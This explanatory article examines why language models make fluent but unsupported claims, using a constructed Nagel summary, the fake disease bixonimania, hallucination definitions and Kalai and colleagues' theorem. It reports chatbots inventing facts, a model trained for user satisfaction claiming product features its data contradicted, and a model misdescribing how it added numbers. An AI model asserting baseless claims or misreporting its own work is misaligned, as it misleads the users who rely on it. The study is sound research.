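# Fluent claims that nothing supports: a characteristic failure of language models

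## What does it mean to say that nothing supports a model's claim?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, one small piece at a time, what is likely to come next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models, and people use them to answer questions, summarise documents, write code and draft scholarly papers. Their prose is nearly always grammatical and usually sounds confident, but some of the claims in it are unsupported. An unsupported claim is a statement presented as fact that does not appear in the document the user supplied, that no source confirms, and that the text gives no argument for. Such a claim can still be true by chance, as a lucky guess can.

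Invented or false output is usually called "hallucination", but people disagree about what the word covers. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) use it for plausible falsehoods and mention a common alternative definition, output "not grounded in the training data (or prompt)". A true statement with no ground is a hallucination under the alternative definition but not under their main one. What could count as a ground for a model's sentence depends on how the model produces it.

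### How a language model writes

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook, define a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. Their example starts with the phrase "So long and thanks for". From this the model computes a probability for each possible next word: 0.44 for "all", 0.33 for "the", 0.15 for "your", and so on. The program then picks a word, either the most probable one or one that it draws at random in proportion to the probabilities. Suppose it picks "all". It adds "all" to the phrase and runs the whole computation again, and this time "the" comes out at 0.77. The loop goes on until the model generates a special marker that ends the response. (Strictly, the units are tokens, which are words or parts of words.)

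The model's context is the text it works from at each step, including its own output so far. If the second sentence of an answer contains an invention, that invention is part of the context for the tenth. The model assigns probabilities to individual words. A probability of 0.77 for "the" measures how likely that word is to come next in text of this kind, not how likely the finished sentence is to be true.

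The probabilities come from the model's weights, which are numbers set during training. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion of them and was trained on more than 15 trillion tokens of text. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, an algorithm has the model guess the next word of a real text, compares the guess with the actual word, and adjusts the weights to make that word more probable. The weights come to hold a great deal of knowledge this way, because completing "The author of 'A Room of One's Own' is" takes more than grammar. Asked who wrote *The Origin of Species*, a well-trained model gives a high probability to "Charles" and then to "Darwin". It produces this correct answer without consulting any book.

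Kalai and colleagues argue that producing text one word at a time does not explain unsupported claims. Their statistical analysis of error does not depend on next-word prediction, and people also speak one word at a time. Evidence from inside a model supports this. In *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), researchers at Anthropic, which makes Claude, studied one of the company's models as it completed a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". The concept "rabbit" was active in the network before the second line began. When the researchers suppressed it, the line ended in "habit" instead, and when they inserted "green", the line ended in "green". So a model can select the end of a sentence before writing its beginning, but the word-by-word procedure has no step that ties the sentence to a source.

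### What later training adds

A model that has only been pretrained does little besides continue text. In their textbook, Jurafsky and Martin give the example of an early GPT model that was told to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old. It responded with another instruction of the same type, about explaining gravity. Developers correct this with further training, which the textbook divides into three parts.

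In instruction tuning, the model learns from tens or hundreds of thousands of instructions paired with good responses. In preference alignment, it learns from pairs of responses in which a person or another model has marked one as better. The preferred response can contain false statements. In one pair from the textbook, about whether ketchup is a smoothie, the preferred answer falsely states that Americans call all processed foods in bottles "smoothies". The last part, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, uses tasks whose answers a program can check. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers use it where a task requires factual correctness, as in mathematics or code.

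This last method comes closest to requiring support for a claim, since a wrong sum gets no reward. But it tests the result without requiring a source, and some of the tests check only form, so a response can pass them and still be false. For example, Jurafsky and Martin cite a task that calls for an essay on aluminium cans with more than thirty sentences and the words "waste", "material" and "meal".

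None of these stages, as the textbook describes them, requires the model to have a source for a sentence. Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) made the same observation about pretraining in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, writing that it leaves models "often oblivious to the source(s)" of what they have learned. They generated 100,000 short documents of facts about fictitious people, gave each document an identifier, and trained a model on the documents with the identifiers inserted. They then trained it to answer questions about some of the documents and name the identifier. Afterwards, it could do this reasonably well for the other documents too. The experiment was small and artificial, and each fact appeared in exactly one document, so the result is weak evidence about citing the open web. It does suggest that developers have to build in the link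 between a fact and its source. Some may already do so privately. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the public knows little about how most advanced models are made.

Products also give models access to search. The model generates a search command, and ordinary software runs it and adds the results to the context. The model still predicts tokens as before, but having relevant pages in the context makes a well-founded sentence much easier to produce. There is still no guarantee that the next sentence will follow the pages, which Khalifa and colleagues count among the major limitations of retrieval.

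### Four things that can support a claim

In everyday speech the context of a remark is the whole situation around it. For a language model it is narrower and quite literal. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines it as the set of tokens included when the model generates text, which takes in instructions, tools, outside data and the earlier conversation. Grounding, in the sense that matters here, is the relation between a claim and the material that supports it. (Linguists also use the word for the way people in conversation signal that they have understood each other, which is a different matter.)

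A claim in a model's text can have its ground in any of these:

- the supplied context, such as a document that the user pasted in;
- a source that the model retrieved or cited, or that a reader could find;
- knowledge that training stored in the weights;
- an argument in the text itself, with premises and steps.

The categories in this list overlap, since a page that a search returns is both a source and part of the context. The more important difference is in what a reader can check. Anyone with the supplied document can compare it with the claim. A reader can open a cited source, though this may require library access, and can read through an argument on the page to see whether its conclusion follows.

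A model's stored knowledge consists of billions of numbers, with no readable line recording that Darwin wrote *The Origin of Species* or which book or website the fact came from. Asking the model doesn't solve this problem. Anthropic's researchers traced how Claude added 36 and 59 and found two parallel computations, one for the rough size of the answer and one for its last digit. When asked how it got 95, Claude described the schoolbook method of carrying the one, generating the kind of text people write about addition. The researchers' tools work better, but they captured only a fraction of the computation, and understanding what they captured took hours of human effort even for a prompt of a few dozen words.

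Stored knowledge is often very good, and it would be odd to call the Darwin answer baseless. But a reader cannot tell from the sentence alone whether it is knowledge or a guess. To rely on it, the reader has to find something outside the model that confirms it, and that source then supports the claim. A claim therefore counts as unsupported when nothing in the context, in sources someone could find, or in the argument given backs it, and this applies equally to claims that came from the weights.

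The test also does not depend on what caused the model to write the sentence. A page can support a claim that the model produced without using the page. That matters to someone studying the model, but a reader deciding whether to repeat the claim mostly needs to know what is on the page.

### Four sentences about a bat

Suppose a user gives a model pages 436 to 446 of the philosopher Thomas Nagel's *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?* (1974), without the title page, and asks for a summary. In the paper, Nagel argues that existing attempts to explain the mind in physical terms leave out the subjective side of experience. The following answer was written to illustrate these distinctions and is not real model output.

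> Nagel holds that an organism has conscious mental states only if there is something it is like to be that organism. He concludes that physicalism, the view that mental states are physical states, is false. The paper appeared in *The Philosophical Review* in 1974. Most philosophers now regard the bat example as the paper's weakest point.

Nagel's paper supports the sentence about consciousness. On page 436 he says that a creature is conscious if being that creature is like something for it, and that otherwise it is not. The summary correctly gives the second half of that claim.

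The extract contradicts the sentence about physicalism. Nagel writes on page 446 that "it would be a mistake to conclude that physicalism must be false." He thinks nobody can yet understand physicalism, because nobody has a conception of how it might be true. He also allows, two pages after the extract ends, that there is some reason to believe sensations are physical processes. The misreading is easy to make because he says on page 437 that a physical account of the subjective character of experience seems impossible, and a reader who stopped there might well expect him to reject physicalism.

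The sentence about publication is true. The cover sheet of the archived copy lists *The Philosophical Review*, volume 83, number 4, October 1974, pages 435 to 450. None of this is in the extract, so a model that wrote the sentence would presumably have drawn on its weights. A user who wanted only a summary of the extract could fairly object to the sentence, but it would help a user who wanted to cite the paper and could quickly confirm the details.

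The remaining sentence is about what most philosophers think. The extract has nothing on the subject, and a paper from 1974 could hardly report what philosophers think now. The summary cites no source and gives no argument, though an argument would not have been enough. Nagel grants that he could have raised his problem with other species, and a critic might use that to argue that the bats add little, but this wouldn't show how many philosophers agree. One hostile article would support "some philosophers", but "most" needs a survey, or a review of the literature by someone who has read widely in it. Such evidence could still turn up, so the verdict on this sentence is provisional in a way that the verdict on the physicalism sentence is not.

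### Why fluency matters

All four sentences read equally well. Each is short and plain, with no "perhaps". Readers ordinarily take such wording as a sign that the writer is sure and has some reason to be. In a model's output, this confidence is only a quality of the prose. The model does compute probabilities, but they are for the next token, and most users never see them.

When a person gives a specific detail, it is reasonable to infer that they checked it, because detail takes effort. Someone who writes "volume 83, number 4" has almost certainly looked it up, or else knows they are making it up. A model can produce the volume number in a few tokens, about as many as "some years ago" takes. It can produce correct form just as easily. OpenAI's plain-language account *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that large pretrained models rarely misspell words or leave a bracket open.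 Training picks up the regular patterns of spelling and brackets, but arbitrary, rarely mentioned facts follow no such pattern, so a model can punctuate a reference correctly and still get the date wrong.

Some evidence suggests that polished prose used to indicate the quality of scholarly work but no longer does. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, studied 2.1 million preprints from three repositories. They used the vocabulary of the abstracts to sort recent papers into likely human-written and likely model-assisted, and measured the complexity of the writing by sentence length and syllables per word. They then checked which papers from 2023 onwards had reached a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024. More complex prose went with a better chance of publication among the human-written papers, but a worse chance among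 the model-assisted ones. Expert reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine-learning conference showed the same reversal.

These are correlations, and the sorting is imperfect because it will miss authors who heavily rewrote a model's draft. The data also predate the current generation of models, and complex sentences are only a proxy for whether the writer checked the claims. Still, Kusumegi and colleagues found the reversal with several other measures of style, including promotional language, and it held after they controlled for field and date. On these figures, an editor who still treats elaborate prose as a sign of careful work would favour the weaker of the model-assisted papers.

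## How does an unsupported claim differ from a false one?

A claim is false if it doesn't match the world, and unsupported if a reader can find nothing to back it. Truth and support usually go together because decent sources are mostly right, but a claim can have either without the other. The table sorts the four sentences about Nagel's paper by truth and support. None of them is both supported and false, so a claim about an invented disease called bixonimania fills that cell.

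| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | Nagel's condition for conscious mental states; the paper's publication details | "Bixonimania is a condition caused by excessive exposure to blue light" |
| Unsupported | Most philosophers regard the bat example as the weakest point (if they do) | Nagel concludes that physicalism is false; most philosophers regard the bat example as the weakest point (if they don't) |

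The sentence about most philosophers appears twice because a reader can't tell from the summary whether it is true. If a survey confirmed it, it would move to the supported row. The publication details are in that row because a reader can confirm them from the archived cover sheet.

### A disease with references

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented the disease bixonimania as a teaching aid. In an interview for Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, she said few of her students understood where language models get their data. She wanted a clear case of a model turning a loose mention on the web into a full-blown disease. Early in 2024 her team published two blog posts and two papers on a preprint server, which hosts studies before peer review. The papers described sore eyes and discoloured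 eyelids, supposedly caused by blue light from screens.

Anyone who read the papers properly could have seen that they were fake. The lead author's name translates as "the Lying Loser", and his university and its city do not exist. The methods section contained a description of fifty made-up patients and an explicit statement that the entire paper was made up. The acknowledgements included thanks to colleagues on the Starship Enterprise, and the funders included a Sideshow Bob Foundation.

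Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* takes the chatbots' April 2024 answers from a report in *Nature*. Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition". Google's Gemini attributed it to blue light (quoted in the table), and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might fit. Some of these answers are less striking because the questions already named the disease. Other questions mentioned discoloured eyelids and blue light, the supposed cause, but not the name. In Osmanovic Thunström's own conversations, the chatbot first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies, and reached bixonimania only after she had ruled those out and mentioned long hours at a screen.

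Osmanovic Thunström traces the answers to Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages that developers use for training. But the material had been online for only a few weeks when the April answers appeared, so the chatbots more likely found it through live web search. If so, they were repeating pages about bixonimania that they had in their context rather than inventing anything.

Whether the claim belongs in the supported row depends on how far one reads. The title and the description of the symptoms support it, but the methods section removes that support. A clearer case came later, when a peer-reviewed article cited one of the preprints and described bixonimania as an emerging condition. A doctor who relied on that article would have had reasonable grounds for a false belief. In March 2026 the journal retracted the article, and the preprint server took down both papers, so the claim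 lost most of its support without becoming any more false.

A reader who checked only whether the reference existed would have missed the error, because the preprint was real. The error was in its contents, and finding it required looking at the methods section or having some medical knowledge.

### One sentence under several definitions

Researchers have classified such cases in several ways, and their terms do not match. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) divides hallucinations in summaries into intrinsic ones, which misrepresent material in the document, and extrinsic ones, which add material the document does not contain. The sentence about physicalism is intrinsic, because it gets Nagel's own discussion wrong. The sentences about publication and about most philosophers are extrinsic. The correct publication date still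 counts as a hallucination, because the paper's scheme includes "factual" hallucinations, which are additions that happen to be true.

More recent work usually uses the terms faithfulness and factuality. *Context-Fidelity Boosting* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes a faithfulness hallucination as output that contradicts, ignores or fabricates information relative to the supplied context. A factuality hallucination conflicts with verifiable facts about the world, whatever the context contains. The two standards conflict in NQ-Swap, one of the paper's test sets, which gives the model a passage altered to contradict what the model learned in training. The model scores a point if it gives the false answer from the passage and loses the point if it gives the true one.

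Zhang and colleagues used the test to evaluate a method that raises the probability of words found in the supplied source. They applied its most elaborate version to Llama 2 13B, an open model from 2023. Accuracy was 64% on a test set where the passage agreed with the model's stored knowledge, and 11% on NQ-Swap. The two sets differ in other ways, and the model is old and small. Still, the gap suggests that faithfulness is hard to measure on ordinary documents. When the passage and the stored knowledge agree, a correct answer doesn't show which of them the model used.

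*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2023) defines a test for whether a source supports a sentence, regardless of whether the source is right. A sentence *s* is attributable to an identified source *A* if an ordinary reader would accept the statement "According to *A*, *s*". The publication sentence is attributable to the cover sheet but not to the extract, because a reader couldn't learn the date from the extract.

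Other writers include falsehood in the definition. Kalai and colleagues mainly use "hallucination" to mean a plausible falsehood. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, a long survey by Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), describes it as stating incorrect "facts" with high confidence. Some researchers would make high confidence essential. The next table applies the schemes to the publication sentence, with only the extract as context, and to the bixonimania sentence, with a planted preprint as context.

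| Scheme | "The paper appeared in *The Philosophical Review* in 1974" | "Bixonimania is a condition caused by excessive exposure to blue light" |
|---|---|---|
| Maynez and colleagues | Extrinsic hallucination, though factual | No hallucination |
| Faithfulness (Zhang and colleagues) | Hallucination | No hallucination |
| Factuality (Zhang and colleagues) | No hallucination | Hallucination |
| Rashkin and colleagues | Not attributable to the extract | Attributable to the preprint, if the reader overlooks the methods section |
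| Kalai and colleagues; Yang and colleagues | No hallucination | Hallucination |

The two sentences get opposite verdicts in every row. This makes it risky to compare hallucination rates from different studies, because a model could improve on one definition while getting worse on another. None of the definitions is wrong, because they suit different needs. A lawyer who asks for a summary of a contract needs it to be faithful to that contract, and a true statement about some other contract would be a serious error. A patient with sore eyes needs a true answer, and one that is faithful to a source written as a joke would not help.

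The test for an unsupported claim is closest to Rashkin and colleagues' test, except that the reader can look beyond one named source and must also judge whether a source is good enough. This wider search can never cover everything, so a judgment of "unsupported" always depends on how hard someone looked. People also disagree about which sources are good enough, as the preprint shows.

### Frankfurt's bullshitter

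Philosophers have instead asked about the attitude behind a claim. Harry Frankfurt's 1986 essay *On Bullshit* distinguishes the bullshitter from the liar. A liar has to keep track of the truth to lead people away from it, while a bullshitter "pays no attention to it at all". Fisher (2024), in *Large language models and their big bullshit potential*, gives the example of a visiting politician who tells a town that its people make it wonderful. He doesn't know or care whether this is true, as long as the audience thinks he is sincere.

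Frankfurt also said that bullshit "need not be false", in a passage quoted in Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*, a blog post about a philosophy paper of the same name. The politician may be right about the town, for example, so Frankfurt's concept fits unsupported claims better than lying or error does.

Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argued in 2024 that chatbots fit Frankfurt's description of a bullshitter. They define bullshit as any utterance produced with indifference to its truth. It is hard bullshit if the speaker intends to mislead the audience about his aims, and soft bullshit if he doesn't. They argue that ChatGPT produces at least soft bullshit, whether or not it has intentions. If it has none, it can't intend to convey truths. If it has some, its design suggests that it intends to produce text that passes for human writing, and true sentences are just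 a frequent by-product. They are more tentative about hard bullshit, which would require that the program's function of imitating a person in conversation amounts to an intention to pass itself off as one.

The first half of this argument proves less than it seems to. A model's lack of intention to convey truth doesn't settle whether something in the model makes true sentences more likely than false ones, or how much more likely. A thermostat, for example, doesn't intend to keep a room at twenty degrees, but the room's temperature still controls what it does.

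*The Polite Liar* (2025) tries to locate the indifference in the training process itself. It defines bullshit as assertion "governed by audience-impression payoffs rather than evidential warrant", and argues that training on human preferences fits this definition because it rewards fluency, helpfulness and tone, none of which encodes truth. This overstates the case, because raters who notice a false statement will tend to mark the answer down, and training on tasks with checkable answers rewards correctness directly. The argument is much more convincing for claims that raters cannot easily check, where an impressive answer earns the same reward as a well-founded one.

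### An experiment on indifference

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, tried to measure indifference. Their Bullshit Index compares what a model asserts with what it would bet on. For each statement they estimate the model's internal belief *p*, a number between 0 and 1, from the probability it assigns to the answer "true" on a multiple-choice question. They then record whether the model affirms the statement in its actual output. The index is

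BI = 1 − |*r*|, where *r* = ((μ₁ − μ₀) / σ) × √(*q*(1 − *q*)).

Here μ₁ is the average belief for statements the model affirms, μ₀ is the average for those it denies, σ is the standard deviation of the beliefs, and *q* is the share of statements affirmed. Suppose a model has a belief of 0.9 in two statements and 0.1 in two others. If it affirms the first pair and denies the second, *r* is 1 and the index is 0. If it affirms one from each pair, *r* is 0 and the index is 1, which means complete indifference. If it affirms only the two it rates as unlikely, *r* is −1 and the index is 0 again, because a consistent liar's claims still depend on what it believes to be true.

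In their main experiment, an assistant helped a shopper choose between three products. The researchers controlled what the assistant knew about the cheapest one. In some scenarios the data showed that this product had the feature the shopper wanted, in others the data showed that it didn't, and in the rest the data didn't show either way. They compared Llama-3-8b, a small open model from Meta, before and after extra training that rewarded immediate user satisfaction.

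| What the assistant's data showed | Claimed the feature was present, before | Claimed the feature was present, after |
|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing either way | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Feature absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The middle row matters most here because it shows the plainest kind of unsupported claim. The assistant had no information about the feature but stated as fact that the product had it. The figures also show that the assistant's claims became less informative to shoppers. Before the extra training, it was about seven times as likely to claim the feature when the product had it as when the product lacked it. Afterwards, it was only 1.4 times as likely. Liang and colleagues found that the model had not become much more confused about the facts, and that its estimated beliefs worsened less than its reports of them did.

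This is good evidence that training can make a model indifferent to truth. It also counts against the idea that every language model is indifferent by nature, because before the extra training the same model answered that it did not know in 62% of the cases where the data left the question open. The researchers chose a reward that encourages flattery, so the size of the change does not apply to commercial assistants, whose developers also reward other things.

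The index also misses some unsupported claims, because a model that sincerely reports a baseless hunch scores close to 0. Liang and colleagues have a separate category for these, "unverified claims", meaning assertions made without evidence or credible support. They had another model assign the labels. When people did the same labeling, agreement among them was barely above chance for some categories, so figures that depend on these labels are less reliable than the shopping results.

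### Do models track the truth anyway?

Some philosophers doubt that a language model can have any internal state that aims at truth. *Are language models rational?* (2024) sets out the argument that training adjusts a model to capture how text continues, so its internal states are correct or incorrect according to how well they do that, not according to whether they are true. On this view, none of them is a belief, because a belief must have truth as its standard.

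*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) replies that this argument confuses a system's goal with its means. Natural selection favours organisms that leave descendants, yet it has produced animals that perceive their surroundings fairly accurately, because accuracy helps them reproduce. Representing which sentences are true might likewise make it easier for a model to predict text. Routledge (2025), in *ChatGPT is not bullshit*, compares a model to a compass, which responds only to a magnetic field but still helps people find north. After "Shakespeare wrote Romeo and", the most likely next word, "Juliet", also makes the sentence true.

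A language model can fail like a compass near a piece of iron, which points in the wrong direction but looks the same as it always does. Text is a good guide to truth on subjects that many people have written about accurately. Where few have, or where people were joking, the most probable words can be wrong, and the sentence reads just as well.

There is some direct evidence that models carry internal signals of whether a statement is true. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) examined models as they processed simple statements that were clearly true or false, and found patterns that separated the two. In larger models, these patterns carried over better to new subjects. The paper also warned that earlier methods of this type may have detected something that only correlates with truth. *Cognitive Dissonance* (2023) examined cases where such a signal disagrees with the model's output. A few looked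 like deception, but most seemed to occur because the model produces the signal and the output in different ways. A model can therefore carry information about whether a statement is true and still output the opposite. This is evidence against complete indifference to truth, but it does little to help readers, who see only the output.

Developers can also train models to check their answers more. Fisher asked ChatGPT about an occasion when John Major, the former British prime minister, fell into a pond. In October 2023 it produced a detailed account, including photographers and Major's good-natured smile. In November, given the same prompt, it responded that no such incident was documented. Fisher takes this as a sign that ChatGPT may have begun to check its answers, though she does not claim to know the cause. Two responses are weak evidence, because a model picks its words partly at random.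 Her general conclusion, that models can bullshit but don't have to, fits the shopping experiment better than this anecdote.

### Does bullshit need a mind?

Fisher's more basic objection is that indifference may be an attitude, and a program without a mind has no attitudes. Hicks and colleagues answer that lacking any concern for truth is enough. Fisher also raises a prior question, whether a model says anything at all. Philosophers usually hold that saying something requires an intention to communicate. Wind in the trees can make a sound like "shhh" without telling anyone to be quiet, because nobody intends anything by it.

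She avoids the difficulty by describing the behaviour without mental terms. On her account, a model bullshits when it responds to a request for facts with a statement it has not first assessed for truth. This keeps the useful part of Frankfurt's idea and turns it into a question about mechanism, which researchers can investigate.

Routledge objects that chatbots lack the kind of motive Frankfurt had in mind. Frankfurt thought bullshit dangerous because the bullshitter has some other aim and lets it override the truth. An actor rehearsing a script is indifferent to whether the lines are true but has no such aim, and nobody calls that bullshit. The people who build and use chatbots may well have such an aim, like keeping customers happy or getting an essay in on time. But the bullshit is then in particular decisions those people make, and it no longer follows that everything a chatbot produces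 is bullshit.

Hicks and colleagues accept that conclusion. They say a chatbot is bullshitting even when it gets things right, because the same process produces all its output. The term's main weakness for a reader is that it applies equally to "Darwin wrote *The Origin of Species*" and to a claim about an invented disease, so it doesn't help in deciding which one to rely on.

"Confabulation" is the main rival term. Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, argue for choosing metaphors about models more carefully, with "hallucination" as their example. De Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues (2026) explain in *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?* that in psychiatry, to hallucinate is to perceive things that are not there, and to confabulate is to fill gaps in memory with invented stories. Confabulation is closer to what happens when a model supplies a detail that its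 training did not determine, and the term implies no wish to deceive. But it fits the physicalism sentence poorly, because there was no gap to fill. Nagel's words were in the context, and the summary got them wrong. It does not fit bixonimania either, because the story came from somebody else.

### What a speaker needs before asserting something

Philosophers also debate what entitles a person to assert something. In *Knowledge and its Limits* (2000), Timothy Williamson defends the knowledge norm, which is that one should assert only what one knows. He argues partly from lotteries, where a high probability of being right is not enough to justify an assertion. Suppose a man tells a friend that her ticket, one of a million, has lost, and she learns that he hadn't seen the result. He was almost certain to be right, but she can fairly complain that he didn't know.

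Under a justification norm, a speaker needs only good grounds for an assertion. Jennifer Lackey, in *Norms of Assertion* (2007), supports such a norm with the example of a teacher who rejects evolution for religious reasons. The teacher recognises that the scientific evidence favours evolution, so she tells her pupils that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*. She does not believe this, and therefore does not know it, but her statement seems proper.

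The knowledge norm and the justification norm differ on claims that are supported but false. A doctor who repeated the peer-reviewed claim about bixonimania before its retraction broke the knowledge norm, perhaps blamelessly, but at least arguably met the justification norm. Both norms rule out unsupported claims, even true ones. Only a norm that required truth alone would allow a lucky guess.

Lackey's example of the teacher shows that a statement can have good grounds even if the speaker doesn't believe it, so we can ask whether a model's sentence has good grounds without first settling whether the model believes anything. The parallel is incomplete, since the teacher knows what the grounds are and chose her words because of them. Norms of assertion also apply to speakers, and if a model is not a speaker, they apply to the person who publishes its text. Whether anyone can then treat that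 text as testimony is a further question.

### Why a true claim can still be defective

Suppose most philosophers do regard the bat example as the weakest point of Nagel's paper, though nobody has asked them. The model's sentence is then true, so a reader who repeats it will not mislead anyone. One could reasonably ask what is wrong with it.

One answer is that the sentence is true by luck, since the model might well have produced the same words if opinion among philosophers had gone the other way. This is convincing for a pure guess, but less so as an account of everything that comes from the weights. A model trained on a great deal of philosophy could have picked up a real tendency in the literature, much as a well-read philosopher might have a sound hunch about it, and then its success would not be entirely luck.

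However, the reader cannot tell whether the claim was a sound hunch or a guess, and this objection applies either way. A philosopher with a hunch can say where it comes from, and might name six critical articles and a conference. The model's sentence comes with no such support, so anyone who wants to rely on it has to do the survey that it appeared to save them from doing. The wording is partly at fault, because "Some philosophers may find the bat example weak, but I have no source for this" would have properly informed the reader.

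The remaining objection to an unsupported claim that happens to be true is that the same process also produces false ones. In the shopping experiment, some products might have had the feature even though the assistant's data didn't settle the matter, and its claims about those would have been true. But the same trained habit led it to promise the feature in 68% of the cases where its data showed that the feature was missing, so one correct answer would have given a shopper no reason to trust the next.

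The risk of a falsehood grows quickly as a text makes more unsupported claims. Suppose an article contains ten such claims, and each has a 90% chance of being true, independently of the others. The chance that all ten are true is about 35%, so the article probably contains at least one falsehood, and the reader can't tell which claim is false from the true ones around it.

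## Why do language models state things that nothing supports?

In May 2025 Kalai and colleagues asked three popular chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. ChatGPT answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning", completed at Carnegie Mellon University in 2002. The real title is *Probabilistic and On-line Methods in Machine Learning*, and he completed it in 2001. ChatGPT got the university and the general subject right and invented the rest. DeepSeek placed the dissertation at Harvard and Llama placed it at MIT. None of the chatbots searched the web or answered that it did not know.

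The same paper gives the best-known explanation of such answers. Pretraining produces a model that will make some false statements even if all its training text was true. Later training could teach the model to answer "I don't know" instead, but most tests of models give no credit for that. The paper supports the claim about pretraining with a mathematical proof about an idealised model, and the claim about later training with a simple calculation and a conjecture about how developers respond to tests.

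### From judging statements to generating them

The proof connects generating statements to judging whether a given statement is valid. It shows that a model must generate errors if it would judge validity badly.

We can split all the plausible statements of some kind, such as statements of people's birthdays, into a set *V* of valid ones and a set *E* of errors. A pretrained model assigns each statement a probability. Its error rate, err, is the total probability it assigns to *E*, which is how often a statement it generates will be false.

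Now use the same model as a judge. Someone flips a coin. On heads they draw a true statement from the kind of text the model was trained on, and on tails they pick a false one at random from *E*. The model's verdict counts as "valid" if it assigns the statement a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of possible errors, and as "error" otherwise. Call the share of wrong verdicts err_iiv, for "is it valid". Then

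err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ.

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the gap between the total probability the model assigns to all statements above the threshold and their total probability in real text.

To see where the bound comes from, suppose the judge accepts a false statement. The model must then generate that statement with a probability above 1/|*E*|. In the judging test, the same statement has only a 1/(2|*E*|) chance of coming up, because the coin has to land tails first. The statement therefore adds at least twice as much to the generation errors as to the judging errors.

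Suppose instead that the judge rejects a true statement because the model gives it too little probability. A calibrated model gives the statements below the threshold the same total probability as they have in real text. At most |*V*| of these statements are true, and each gets a probability of at most 1/|*E*|, so the true statements get little of the total and the false ones get the rest.

The bound is informative only if δ is usually small, and pretraining tends to make it small. If a model gave too much probability to the statements above the threshold, scaling all those probabilities down would reduce the training loss, so training would not yet have reached a minimum. Kalai and colleagues also reprint a chart from OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report, which shows that the pretrained model's confidence on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy, and that the match was worse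 after reinforcement learning.

### Facts that appear once

The bound is higher when the judging is harder. Spelling is easy to judge because it follows regular patterns. An obscure person's birthday follows none, so if the training text doesn't contain it, the judge can do no better than chance, err_iiv is about one half, and the bound is close to 1. A bound that high makes sense because 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong.

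To estimate how often such questions come up, Kalai and colleagues borrow a method from Alan Turing. Suppose the training text contains 1,000 statements of birthdays, and 200 of them are about people whose birthdays appear only once. If we remove one statement at random, there is a 20% chance that the remaining text doesn't give that person's birthday. So the next statement drawn from the same kind of text should also have about a 20% chance of being about someone new. The share of facts that appear exactly once in training is called the singleton rate. If it is 20%, we should expect a pretrained model to get at least about 20% of such facts wrong.

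The theorem in full is that, with a probability of at least 99%,

err ≥ *sr* − 2/min|*E_c*| − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ,

where *N* is the number of training examples and min|*E_c*| is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. For birthdays, the term with min|*E_c*| is about 0.005. The term with *N* shrinks slowly. With a singleton rate of 20% and perfect calibration, a million training examples give a floor of only about 8%, while a hundred million give about 18%. The rule of thumb is therefore for large bodies of text.

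The theorem uses the facts that appeared once to estimate how much the training text leaves out. It doesn't predict errors on those facts. The paper proves a nearly matching upper bound by describing a model that memorises every fact it has seen, including those that appeared once, and guesses only about the others.

The proof makes several assumptions:

- The training text contains no false statements.
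- Each question has one correct answer, which is random and independent of the answers to other questions.
- There is only one way to write each fact.
- Users ask the same mix of questions as the training text contains.
- The model is nearly calibrated, as pretrained models tend to be.

Dropping the assumption about false statements, or the one about wording, would probably make errors more frequent. The assumption of randomness is a more serious limit on where the theorem applies. A bibliographic reference is only partly arbitrary. If a journal publishes one volume a year, a model can learn to infer the volume number from the date, but not the page numbers. The claim that most philosophers regard the bat example as the weakest point of Nagel's paper is not an arbitrary fact of this kind, so the theorem doesn't predict how often models will make claims like it.

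The lower bound on errors also counts only false statements. A model that guesses at birthdays will be right about once in 365 tries, but its correct guesses are no better supported than its wrong ones. Lucky guesses are much more common when a question has few possible answers, such as which decade a paper appeared in, so the bound can be well below the number of unsupported claims.

Some errors have other causes. When asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek's V3 model answered "2" or "3" in ten trials. The model wasn't missing a fact, since the word was in the question. It receives the word as chunks like "EEP" and "SEE" and handles single letters badly. DeepSeek's R1 model spells the word out before answering and gets it right. Models also repeat mistakes in their training text, which is closer to what happened with bixonimania.

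### How well the bound holds up

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested an earlier version of the theorem that did not include prompts or "I don't know" answers. That version comes from Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). Miao and Kearns trained very simple models, which predict each item only from the one before, on 10,000 statements about films, each listing an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year. As the singleton rate rose from 0% to 100%, the share of the models' statements that were false rose from about 0% to about 50%. This share can be lower than the singleton rate because the theorem subtracts miscalibration from that rate, and miscalibration also rose.

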